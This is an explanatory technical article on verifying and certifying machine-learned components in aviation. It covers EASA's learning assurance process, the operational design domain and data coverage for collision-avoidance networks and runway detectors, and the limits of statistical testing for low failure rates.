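# Verifying, integrating and certifying machine-learned components in aviation: what remains unsolved once a development process exists

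## What does a development process for learned components settle, and what does it leave open?

The behaviour of a machine-learned component comes from a model trained on data, usually a neural network, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers and manufacturers have proposed such components for warning pilots of other traffic, finding a runway in a camera image and helping air traffic controllers. An aviation authority has to approve safety-relevant equipment before it may fly. In Europe this is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and in the United States it is the Federal Aviation Administration. The authority bases its decision on evidence from the developer, but authorities' long experience in judging such evidence is almost entirely with handwritten software.

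EASA has described a development process for learned components, and research groups have extended it and worked through parts of it on example systems. The process sets out the steps a developer takes and their order. Following it does not establish that the finished component is safe, that it will work inside an aircraft, or that an authority can approve it. How much remains to be shown depends heavily on the component's function, with collision avoidance and camera-based perception near opposite ends of the range.

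### Collision avoidance and camera-based perception

Airliners carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), which issues advisories to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), includes ACAS Xa for crewed aircraft, which gives vertical advisories, and ACAS Xu for drones, which also advises turns. The designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which describes how each available action affects what happens at the next step, and solved it in advance by computer. The solution is a very large table that holds a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* (distance, angles, speeds, time to closest approach and so on) and each possible advisory *a*. The system issues the advisory with the highest score for the current state.

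The table is too large for current aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw tables at hundreds of gigabytes and the memory for a heavily thinned-out version at 4 GiB or more, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Neural networks are of interest because they can reproduce most of a table in a few megabytes. Much of the research uses two open-source stand-ins that considerably simplify the real systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical. HCAS fixes both aircraft at a single speed and divides its task among 40 small networks. Each network takes three numbers (the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The networks therefore have few inputs and an exact specification, since the table holds the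 right answer at every grid point.

A network that finds runways or other aircraft in camera images has too many possible inputs to list and no exact definition of the right output. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has ten thousand inputs, each with 256 possible values. The network's output may be the outline of a runway, from which other software works out the aircraft's position on the approach, or a box around a distant aeroplane. Nobody can list the right output for every possible image or define a runway in terms of pixels, and the network would be unnecessary if they could. Engineers can state how accurate the outline has to be, but they can check it only on images that a person or another instrument has already labelled.

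### How aviation assures ordinary software

Engineers start development by asking what happens if a function fails. Under ARP4754B, a guideline from the standards body SAE International, they classify each failure condition by severity and assign a development assurance level (DAL) accordingly. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) places collision avoidance at level B and summarises the scheme roughly as follows.

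| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Accepted rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, multiple deaths | below 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | Large reduction in the aircraft's capabilities, some deaths | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | Significant reduction in capabilities, possibly injuries | below 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | Slight reduction in capabilities, discomfort | below 10⁻³ |
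| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | none set |

The rates apply to the failure condition, which is an event at the level of the aircraft, and not to the code. Software does not wear out, and no test campaign could show directly that a design error will cause a failure less than once in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, therefore does not require a failure probability. It instead sets objectives for how developers write and check the software, 26 at level D and 71 at level A.

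Assurance depends largely on two kinds of evidence, traceability and structural coverage. For traceability, developers refine system requirements into software requirements, then into more detailed requirements and finally into code. They record the links in both directions so that a reviewer can find which requirement a piece of code serves. For structural coverage, developers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests execute. At level C the tests must reach every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition inside a decision affects the outcome on its own. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

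Both weaken when the behaviour comes from training. In the HCAS version that Christensen and colleagues built in 2026, each network has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layer sizes imply 21,105 weights and constants per network. Training adjusts all of them together, in small steps that reduce the total error on the data. Developers can trace the network as a whole to "reproduce the table", and the program that runs it to requirements such as "multiply this matrix by this vector", but they cannot trace the individual weights and constants, which determine the network's behaviour, to any requirement.

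Structural coverage fails in a different way, because it is too easy to achieve. The program that evaluates a network of this kind performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single test with any input executes practically every statement and computes every neuron. A stricter criterion could require each neuron to be on in some test and off in another, but a handful of varied inputs will usually meet that too. The output depends on which combination of neurons is on. With three inputs, a first layer of 100 such neurons can divide the input space into as many as 166,751 regions, each with its own on-off pattern, and the later layers divide it further. Tests can therefore achieve full structural coverage while the network gives wrong advice in a region that none of them entered.

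The conventional route may still work for some learned components. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fitted selected learned functions, including a classifier for runway signs, into existing practice up to level C. They say the standard methods are not enough at higher levels.

### The W-shaped process

EASA's remedy is learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show, with sufficient confidence, that developers found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Conventional aircraft development follows a V. The left arm goes from requirements down to code, and the right arm goes up through levels of testing, each opposite the requirements it checks. EASA adds a second V for data and training, so the learning assurance activities form what it calls the W-shaped process. The ordinary hardware and software around the learned component go through their own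 V in parallel.

Developers first derive requirements for the learned component (EASA calls it the AI/ML constituent) from those for the system or subsystem. They also define the component's operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions and inputs in which it should work. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system. For HCAS, the ODD parameters can simply be the inputs of the networks, but this is largely impossible when the input is a camera image. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, give the example of weather, which belongs in the ODD and in the dataset although it reaches the network only indirectly, through the image.

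Data management comes next. Developers collect, label and prepare data and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points to two objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, from EASA guidance that requires applicants to show that their data are representative and that their verification is complete across every operational dimension. In learning process management, developers then choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and settings such as the number of layers, and set up the training software. After training the model, they examine it in learning process verification. If the results are unsatisfactory, they return to the training settings, the data or the requirements.

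After the middle peak of the W, the model still runs on a workstation. Model implementation converts it into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The conversion can alter the model's behaviour, so the developers verify it again in this form. The next step is to check whether the earlier verification of data and learning was adequate. After that, the developers test the learned component against its requirements, and finally the subsystem and system against theirs.

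A development process for learned components includes steps for addressing errors that data-driven projects easily make, such as testing a model on its training data or never retesting it after conversion. It also leaves a record for an assessor to inspect. But the version that Christensen and colleagues examined in 2025 covered only supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers, and ended with the last test before release. The process also sets goals without prescribing methods. Werner and colleagues observe that EASA leaves developers to find tools and techniques to meet each objective, and EASA's guidance is not yet binding.

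EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean applied the development process to two camera-based applications, landing guidance and traffic detection, in two joint reports. According to Christensen and colleagues, the reports largely confirmed that the process is workable for applications that only assist a human. The first report focused mainly on theory and on networks that have no memory of earlier images. The second covered hardware and software platforms and safety assessment. Neither dealt with changes to a model after certification.

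### What the German Aerospace Center tried

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have since published an extension of the process, a framework for its early steps, and a technical trial on collision avoidance. The differences between the three matter because researchers in this field use the word "validation" for rather modest exercises.

The extension came first, in 2025, when Christensen and colleagues added three definitions at the start: a concept of operations, which describes the system from its users' point of view, then the operational domain, then the ODD. Each has a matching test on the right-hand side. At the end they added an operations phase (release, deploy, operate, monitor) from DevOps, the practice in commercial software of developing and running a product in one continuous loop. Developers would use data from service to develop the next version. Since every new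 version of a level B function would need extensive certification work, they suggest two loops, a fast one at the developer's site, for instance in a flight simulator, and a slow one that goes through certification.

Christensen and colleagues did not apply their process to a real component. They used ACAS X to illustrate what the documents might contain, such as a requirement to update the advisory once per second. They compared the process with a draft industry standard and judged the two compatible. A referee called the work "a theoretical example" and asked for pilot studies. In the published review record, Christensen and colleagues replied that they had none to include and that a follow-up was in preparation.

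They list many problems that remain unsolved. Nobody has yet worked out how the operations phase fits into certification, how much feedback from service is enough, or how to get the data off the aircraft securely. It is also unclear what happens when an updated model needs new hardware. They call it a complex problem to determine whether tests cover an ODD with continuous ranges such as altitude, although one of the steps they add requires this.

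In February 2026, Werner and colleagues went further on a smaller part of the process. Their framework has five steps: the concept of operations, the operational domain, a breakdown of the system into functions, the ODD, and guidance on architecture and the choice of inputs. They applied it to PYCASX, a Python program that contains HCAS and VCAS and connects to a flight simulator. The output is a set of documents, and some of their reasoning is easy to follow. For example, the operational domain allows vertical rates up to 5,000 feet per minute and the ODD looks 60 seconds ahead, so two aircraft moving vertically towards each other can close 10,000 feet, which is the limit for relative altitude in the ODD for VCAS.

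The paper's validation consisted of checking its own documents against a selection of EASA objectives. It reports that they met 72.2 per cent of the requirements fully and the rest partly. The table of results lists eleven requirements, eight met fully and three partly, which would be 72.7 per cent, a small discrepancy. The table also has no entry for two of the seven objectives that the paper set out to consider, both on architecture. More importantly, the case study involved no new data and no training, and it describes no review of the ODD by outside experts, although EASA anticipates expert review as the check. Such an exercise shows that people can fill in the framework for a well-documented system whose standards already supply most of the ranges, but it cannot show that the ODD is complete. The paper's ODD assumes a pilot reaction time of zero seconds and no error in satellite positioning.

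The paper also compares its ODD for HCAS with an earlier one from MLEAP, a research project that EASA initiated. By the paper's count, its ODD has 16 attributes and MLEAP's has six. The paper criticizes the MLEAP version for omitting statistical distributions, which EASA requires, but its own tables specify a distribution only for attributes with a single fixed value. It explains that the other distributions must wait for the data. It also acknowledges that the format cannot express conditions that depend on one another or change over time, and that the framework is not enough for a complete assurance case, the structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. The preferred subject for the next trial is a more data-driven function that no existing standard governs, and camera-based perception would fit that description.

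Only the 2026 paper by Christensen and colleagues reports training networks. The team took the concept of operations from earlier work, then carried out data management, learning process management, training and the verification steps for HCAS and VCAS. The paper does not report the operations phase, the distinctive addition of 2025, and its timing measurements come from a workstation, not from avionics. The aim was to compress a known function, and the table already contains every case that counts, so the team had no unseen grid points to hold back and used the whole table for training, validation and testing. Using the same data for all three would be a serious fault in a component that works from camera images.

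That paper treated the two ODDs as equivalent in the relevant respects and adopted the MLEAP approach, although its five authors had all co-written the framework paper that called the MLEAP ODD insufficient six months earlier. The choice is defensible when the task is only to reproduce a table, because pilot reaction time does not affect whether a network agrees with the table. The process required an ODD both times but did not determine which of the two was adequate.

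### Objectives that nobody may be able to meet

De Grancey and colleagues raised a more basic objection in a 2024 conference paper on the feasibility of EASA's objectives. As Christensen and colleagues report the criticism, the general process is not in dispute, but developers can verify some of the objectives only empirically and others not at all. The unverifiable objectives are the more serious problem. Much engineering evidence is empirical, and an authority can accept an objective that is verified empirically if it knows how much testing to require. But an applicant cannot show that it has met an objective nobody can verify, so the authority has nothing to assess.

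The DLR group took the criticism as a reason to extend the process. More feedback from service would add to the empirical evidence, which partly answers the milder complaint, but it would not help with an objective that is unverifiable in principle.

EASA's Objective LM-04 calls for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how far performance on known data carries over to new inputs from the same ODD. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges in the accompanying text that the bounds available from statistical theory are typically too loose for large networks. A draft revision, still open for comment when they wrote, splits the objective into a part to meet before the model's performance is known and a part to meet after. They argue that their collision-avoidance design satisfies the later part by checking every grid point. They say the theory still cannot satisfy the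 earlier part for large networks.

### Following a process and knowing the product

Records of a completed process show that people carried out the planned activities. They are stronger evidence about the product for hand-written software than for a learned component, because a reviewer can read hand-written code, trace it to a requirement and check whether the two agree. Christensen and colleagues trained every configuration of their networks five times with the same data and settings, and the share of wrong answers varied from run to run, more so in the wider networks. The process records for the five runs would have been identical, so an assessor who looked only at them would have missed the differences in performance.

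The 40 HCAS networks selected from the best runs agreed with the table on average at 99.65 per cent of about 2.15 million grid points, which leaves some 7,500 wrong. The team found these errors by comparing the networks' output with the table at every grid point, and stored the correct advisories in a small supplementary table that the system consults first. That comparison is evidence about the product, and it would hold even for a network whose development process was unknown. It covers only the grid points, though. The system rounds each real encounter to the nearest grid point, and the comparison does not establish that the advisory there is right for the encounter itself.

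The team could make the comparison because someone had already solved the problem and the inputs were few enough to list in a table. A team developing a runway detector can follow and document the same steps just as carefully, but it will have no such table to compare the detector with.

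## Do the data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly?

Developers who cannot list every input have to argue from a sample. They define the operational design domain (ODD), collect data, and show that the data cover the ODD well enough to support a claim about every condition in it.

### Parameters, ranges and dependencies

An ODD begins as a list of parameters, each with a range or a set of allowed values. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines an ODD for a camera system that finds the runway during landing, with six parameters for the aircraft's position and attitude.

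| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

They call everything within these ranges the generic landing approach cone. They then narrowed the domain further by requiring that the runway have the standard stripes at its threshold, that it be fully visible, and that the aircraft not be in the approach cone of a second runway. They added the last condition because a detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use. Such a restriction must be reported to the system's designers, who must either accept it or find another way to select the runway.

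A list of parameter ranges is usually not enough to describe an operational design domain (ODD), because some combinations of values within those ranges do not occur in real conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and ranges the taxonomy of an ODD and the relations between parameters its ontology. Landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) likewise lets the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. EASA also expects developers to add parameters for the sensor, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or blur from vibration. (The objective numbers in this section are from Issue 2. A proposed third issue, which EASA opened for comment, changes many of them.) Road-vehicle engineers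 usually build an ODD from driving scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, propose that aviation start from the data instead and state the parameters explicitly.

Once the ranges exist, developers can check each record against them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports such a check on LARD, an open dataset of runway images that Cappi and colleagues helped create. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (about 64 per cent) lay inside the approach cone, and the researchers removed the rest before training. They checked only the geometry, although their written ODD also requires clear daylight and no adverse weather.

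A check of this kind finds data outside the domain. Finding parts of the domain that have no data is harder.

### Missing regions and wrong proportions

A dataset is complete if it has data from every relevant region of the ODD, and representative if those regions occur in the proportions that the ODD specifies. Developers have no evidence about how the component performs in a region without data. Even with a complete dataset, the error rate they measure will differ from the one crews experience if the proportions are wrong.

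Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose a combination of conditions occurs in one approach out of 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 approaches has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it at all. Developers can deliberately add examples, but then the combination becomes more common in the data than in service. EASA still wants developers to address both properties in each of the training, validation and test sets.

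EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the parameter space into small boxes and counting the data points in each. It suggests checking representativeness with statistical tests that compare the distribution of the data with the intended one. It sets no minimum count and no threshold. Drawing on MLEAP, it says developers must assess completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

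### How many combinations are enough?

If an ODD has ten parameters and developers divide each into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Each further parameter multiplies that number by five.

Pairwise coverage requires far fewer tests. For any two parameters, each of the 25 combinations of their ranges must occur in at least one test, whatever the values of the other eight parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, which gives 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a well-chosen set of 50 is sufficient. The same construction with 50 tests works for up to 36 parameters, so the number of tests hardly grows as parameters are added.

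Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it does not try to cover combinations of three or more conditions. A runway detector might fail only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is heading towards the sun. A pairwise set will include each pair of these conditions, but possibly in three different tests, all of which the detector passes. Ten parameters with five ranges each have 15,000 combinations of three conditions. Each test contains 120 of them, so 50 tests cover at most 6,000 and miss at least 60 per cent. Pairwise testing is popular for ordinary software because many faults depend on only one or two settings. There is no comparable reason to expect this of a neural network, whose output depends on all its inputs jointly.

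The coverage criterion an applicant would have to meet is not settled. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, read EASA's objective LM-16 as anticipating pairwise coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, published the same year by largely the same DLR team, requires data in every combination that remains after a justified reduction.

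### Filling every combination for collision avoidance

The team tried the stricter criterion on VCAS, the simplified system for vertical advice. It divided relative altitude into 100 bins of 30 feet, the vertical rate of each aircraft into 32 bins, and the time to closest approach into 60 bins of one second. The previous advisory can take nine values. These five inputs alone give 55,296,000 combinations.

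Two simplifications reduced this number by a factor of 288. The team put all vertical rates of the intruder into one bin, because the intruder flew level in the simulations, and all nine previous advisories into another. That left 192,000 combinations. Next came a limit from physics. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close only a certain height difference in the time left, so the team kept only states with

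|*h*| ≤ 100 + 53.3 τ,

where *h* is the relative altitude in feet and τ the time to closest approach in seconds. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 630 feet. Finally, the team removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

The dataset held 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, which fell into 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62 per cent. Before the team applied the physical constraints, the rows filled 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, so the constraints removed more than two thirds of the filled combinations. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The analysis is useful because it lists the 74,415 empty combinations, which developers can turn into new simulations.

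The team calls its reduction conservative and says that it discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit but much less so for the other cuts. The previous advisory is an input to the component and can change the right advice for the same geometry, so a test after "clear of conflict" provides no evidence about the same encounter after "descend". Removing the diverging encounters is justified only while the intruder flies level, since an intruder that descends faster than the aircraft below it is closing the gap. Removing them also assumes that the component gives good advice, which is what the tests are meant to check. If the component wrongly tells an aircraft 200 feet below an intruder to stop descending and climb, the two no longer diverge.

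The coverage percentage also depends on where the developers set the limits. For relative altitude in VCAS, the DLR group used limits of 1,500, 2,800 and 3,000 feet in three 2026 papers. Doubling the range at the same bin width doubles the number of bins and halves coverage, unless the added bins contain data. The group says it wanted to demonstrate the procedure, not settle the numbers. An applicant would have to set and justify the limits before calculating coverage.

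Even full coverage would be limited evidence. A bin counts as covered once it contains one record, and the team acknowledges that this shows only that a test exercised the region, not that the component behaved correctly there. The right advice can also change from "climb" to "descend" within a bin.

### The right proportions, compared with what?

To judge representativeness, developers need a target distribution for each parameter. Stefani and colleagues propose to take it from operational data where these exist, otherwise from simulation, then from physical assumptions, and from expert knowledge or standards as the last resort. They then compare the target share *P*(*x*) of each bin with the observed share *Q*(*x*) by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

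*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)].

The measure is zero when the distributions agree and grows quickly when the target distribution puts weight on bins where the data have little or none. EASA prescribes no thresholds, so the paper proposes calling values below 0.05 excellent and values of 0.5 or more a failure. It applies the method to simulated encounters for HCAS and VCAS.

| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins with data | Divergence |
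|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | normal | 89.65% | 1.038 |
| VCAS: own vertical rate | normal | 64.35% | 1.551 |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 |
| HCAS: distance to intruder | uniform | 100% | 0.024 |
| HCAS: bearing | uniform | 99.41% | 1.116 |
| HCAS: relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.160 |
| HCAS: intruder speed | uniform | 100% | 0.044 |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.002 |

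Relative altitude shows why counting filled bins is not enough. Nearly nine in ten bins contained data, but most of the records lay within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spread them over 2,800 feet above and below it. The data may not be at fault, however. Stefani and colleagues chose the target, a broad normal distribution, by engineering judgement, and they concede that realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes. The failing grade therefore shows that the simulated data differ from an assumed distribution, which they recommend replacing with surveillance data from real traffic.

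They also tried the chi-squared test, one of the methods that EASA names. It rejected even the time to closest approach, which matches its target almost perfectly, because with enough data the test detects differences too small to matter in practice. The test also assumes that records are independent, and successive moments of one simulated encounter are not. They replaced it with Cramér's *V*, which they define as √(χ²/*n*), where χ² is the chi-squared statistic and *n* is the number of records.

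The published values of *V* do not fit this definition. The value for the time to closest approach in VCAS is 0.0013. With 1.97 million records, χ² would then be below 4, whereas chance alone would produce about 99 with 100 bins, and the test would have accepted the parameter easily. The paper's discussion describes a version of *V* that also divides by the degrees of freedom, which would make the results about ten times smaller. If the published values were calculated that way, the value for relative altitude, reported as 0.17 and rated "good", should be about 1.7 under the definition above. That is far beyond the paper's threshold for failure and agrees with the divergence.

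The comparison treats one parameter at a time, so a dataset can contain the right share of night approaches and the right share of hazy approaches but no hazy approaches at night. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to the completeness check, which would detect a combination with no data but not one that is badly underrepresented.

### Drawing the domain around the data

Experts may be unable to state the ranges and dependencies for a complicated environment. Christensen, Köster and colleagues therefore reverse the order and derive the ODD from recorded data. They place a bell-shaped function on each recorded state *xᵢ*,

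αᵢ(*x*) = exp[−½ Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ)² / *w*ᵢₖ²],

which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The widths *w* follow from the spacing between neighbouring records. They combine the functions into a single score, α(*x*) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(*x*)), and count a state as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Held-out records set the threshold so that, for example, at most 10 per cent of new records from the same source fall outside. Developers can also supply forbidden states, and the algorithm then narrows the nearby bells until those states are outside.

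They used 622,110 recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, and compared the result with the known parameter ranges at a million test points. More than 99 per cent of the points the method accepted were inside the known ranges. But at the 10 per cent setting, it accepted only 59 per cent of the points inside the ranges for VCAS and 46 per cent for HCAS. Half of the test points were slightly shifted recorded states, so the method probably accepts an even smaller share of the whole box.

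The method excludes gaps in the data much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. In one experiment, the team withheld all VCAS states with less than 300 feet of separation and less than eight seconds to go. The convex hull included 54.7 per cent of the held-out points from that region. The method included 4.2 per cent, or 0.55 per cent once the team had marked the region as forbidden.

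The low acceptance inside the known ranges could mean that the simulations missed conditions aircraft will meet, or that the box contains states that never occur. The records don't show which explanation is right, though for VCAS and HCAS one can consult the standards. Christensen and colleagues say that their ODD reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes valid ones that don't. If the ODD came from this method alone, the coverage check would also be almost meaningless, because a dataset always covers a domain drawn around it. The method is more useful for checking an ODD written by experts, because it shows where the two ODDs differ.

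### What the parameters leave out of an image

For collision avoidance, a dataset that fills every bin coarsely samples the network's whole input space. Filling every bin does not ensure the same coverage for a network that takes camera images, because the parameters describe the scene and countless images share the same values.

Cappi and colleagues first defined their detector's domain as all images that a camera could see during a landing at a very large set of runways. They called this definition unusable and looked for measurable properties instead. The approach cone and the camera's focal length determine where the runway can appear in the image. They described weather by the range and distribution of brightness and contrast, which may differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal.

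Covering the geometry alone takes a lot of data. Dividing each of the six parameters of the approach cone into five ranges gives 15,625 combinations. The 7,868 LARD training images inside the cone could cover at most about half of them. Adding five ranges each for brightness and contrast would raise the number of combinations to 390,625. Even a dataset that covered every combination could show only dry, freshly painted runways at a few airports.

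Several of the conditions that matter most are hard to turn into parameters:

- Glare depends on the position of the sun, the lens and the wetness of the surface. An image with a bright patch over the runway threshold can have the same average brightness as an evenly lit one.
- Haze lowers contrast, but so does a pale concrete runway in pale surroundings. The contrast value does not distinguish them, although haze hides distant edges first.
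- Wear changes the markings through faded paint, rubber deposits and repairs, in patterns that differ from runway to runway.
- The background may contain roads, canals or taxiways that resemble a runway from some angles and not from others.

Developers can add a parameter for each condition they think of, but EASA says it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds. For images, it mentions methods that reduce each image to a few numbers and look for gaps among them, but the reduction may discard the detail that confuses the network. EASA also describes a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended domain. To test it, developers need datasets from inside and outside that domain, and they can only choose outside examples of kinds they have thought of.

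A coverage report for a camera system can reach 100 per cent even when an important condition is missing, because the percentage refers only to the listed parameters. In the VCAS study, by contrast, the empty bins were visible in the count.

### When can synthetic data stand in for flight data?

Developers can fill gaps with simulator data, which come with exact labels and can cover any position, light or weather that the simulator's programmers have included. LARD combines images from Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator with frames from real landing videos. EASA permits synthetic data to fill gaps, but test sets should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, whose test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. A network that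 reproduces the collision-avoidance table would seem to qualify, because the table itself supplies the right answers, but a runway detector would not.

The exception applies to the answers, not to the mix of encounters. In the DLR simulations the intruder never changed altitude, and the aircraft carried out each avoidance manoeuvre automatically about 30 seconds before closest approach. The recorded vertical rates therefore cluster around the few rates that the advisories command, which helps explain why the aircraft's own vertical rate had the lowest bin coverage in the study by Stefani and colleagues. In real encounters, pilots may respond late, partially or not at all, and intruders may manoeuvre.

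Developers have to show that the network behaves the same way on synthetic and real images. Cappi and colleagues place a frame from a real landing beside replicas from both generators and note how similar the runway's surroundings look, although the weather differs. That the images look alike to people is weak evidence, since a network may rely on textures, sensor noise or compression traces that people do not notice. A stronger test would be to fly real approaches, recreate each frame in the simulator from the recorded position and attitude, and compare the network's errors on the paired images. Besides being equal on average, the errors should increase on the same frames, and by similar amounts, as distance, light or weather changes.

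Such a comparison supports the simulator only in conditions for which real images exist, but developers want synthetic data mainly for conditions without them. If real and synthetic results agree in clear air and light haze, the claim that they also agree in dense haze is an extrapolation. It needs support from some real flights in dense haze, which more synthetic images cannot replace. A simulator also varies only what its programmers thought to vary, so it tends to omit the same things as the list of parameters. If neither includes worn runway markings, synthetic images can fill every bin without ever showing such markings to the network.

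## How much can testing say about errors on new inputs?

An authority needs to know how often a trained network will err on inputs that nobody has recorded yet, but the team that trained it knows only how often it errs on the data they collected. Statistical methods can estimate the error rate on new inputs from the collected data if those data represent the operational design domain (ODD), but the amount of data needed grows quickly as the acceptable error rate falls.

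### Bounds from statistical learning theory

Under Objective LM-04 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, applicants should "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate in operation. A generalisation bound is a tolerance that the gap stays within, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The δ is needed because the training data are a random sample, and there is always a chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Objective LM-14 requires developers to check the bound against the test data.

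As an example, EASA gives a bound that goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

gap < √{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)] / *N*}

*N* is the number of training examples. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension *d* measures how flexible a type of network is. It is the largest number of examples that such a network, given suitable weights, could label yes or no in every possible combination. A network with a large *d* can fit almost anything, including noise, so a low training error is weak evidence that it has learned the right rule.

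Take a yes-or-no classifier about the size of one HCAS network, with 21,105 weights and constants, and assume that *d* equals that number. This is probably a favourable assumption, because the dimension can exceed the number of weights. For a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is

√[(21,105 × 4.55 + 3.0) / 1,000,000] ≈ 0.31.

Even if the network made no errors on the million examples, the bound would guarantee only an error rate below 31 per cent on new ones. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 2.6 billion examples. For a network with 10 million weights, a modest size for image processing, the bound is still 55 per cent after 100 million images. With fewer examples than *d*, the network could have memorised every label, and the bound gives no useful limit.

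The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every set of weights that training could have produced and for every possible distribution of inputs. Real networks usually generalise far better than this worst case. EASA mentions that developers can get tighter bounds by compressing the model, or avoid the dependence on model size by using a large separate test set.

### Testing a finished network

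Once the weights are fixed, testing evaluates a single function, so the bound on its error rate does not depend on the number of weights. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on *n* independent examples by at most √[ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)], with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.2 percentage points.

A sharper calculation is possible when failures are rare. If the network fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit on *p*, which is close to 3/*n* because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that *p* is at most 1 in 1,000. One failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

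The same rule works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

| Rate to be shown, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running continuously | 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

These are the rates for major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions. A large test programme might demonstrate the rate for major conditions, but even that is optimistic, because many of the hours don't exercise the component. A collision-avoidance system has no decision to make when no other aircraft is nearby, and a runway detector works for only a minute or two per flight. Encounters and approaches are therefore better units than hours.

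Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the failure rates required of life-critical software in general are too low to confirm by testing. Direct testing takes too long, for the reason in the table. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as developers repair faults, also need an impractical amount of testing to support such low rates. Redundancy does not remove the problem. Two programs that each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ would fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures were independent, but demonstrating independence at the required level would take as much testing as demonstrating the low failure rate directly. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs to the same specification, the programs failed together more often than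 independence would predict.

The argument applies to handwritten software too, but there authorities can also rely on traceability and structural coverage. Both are weaker for a neural network, so authorities would have to rely more on testing.

### A hundred approaches or 230,000 frames?

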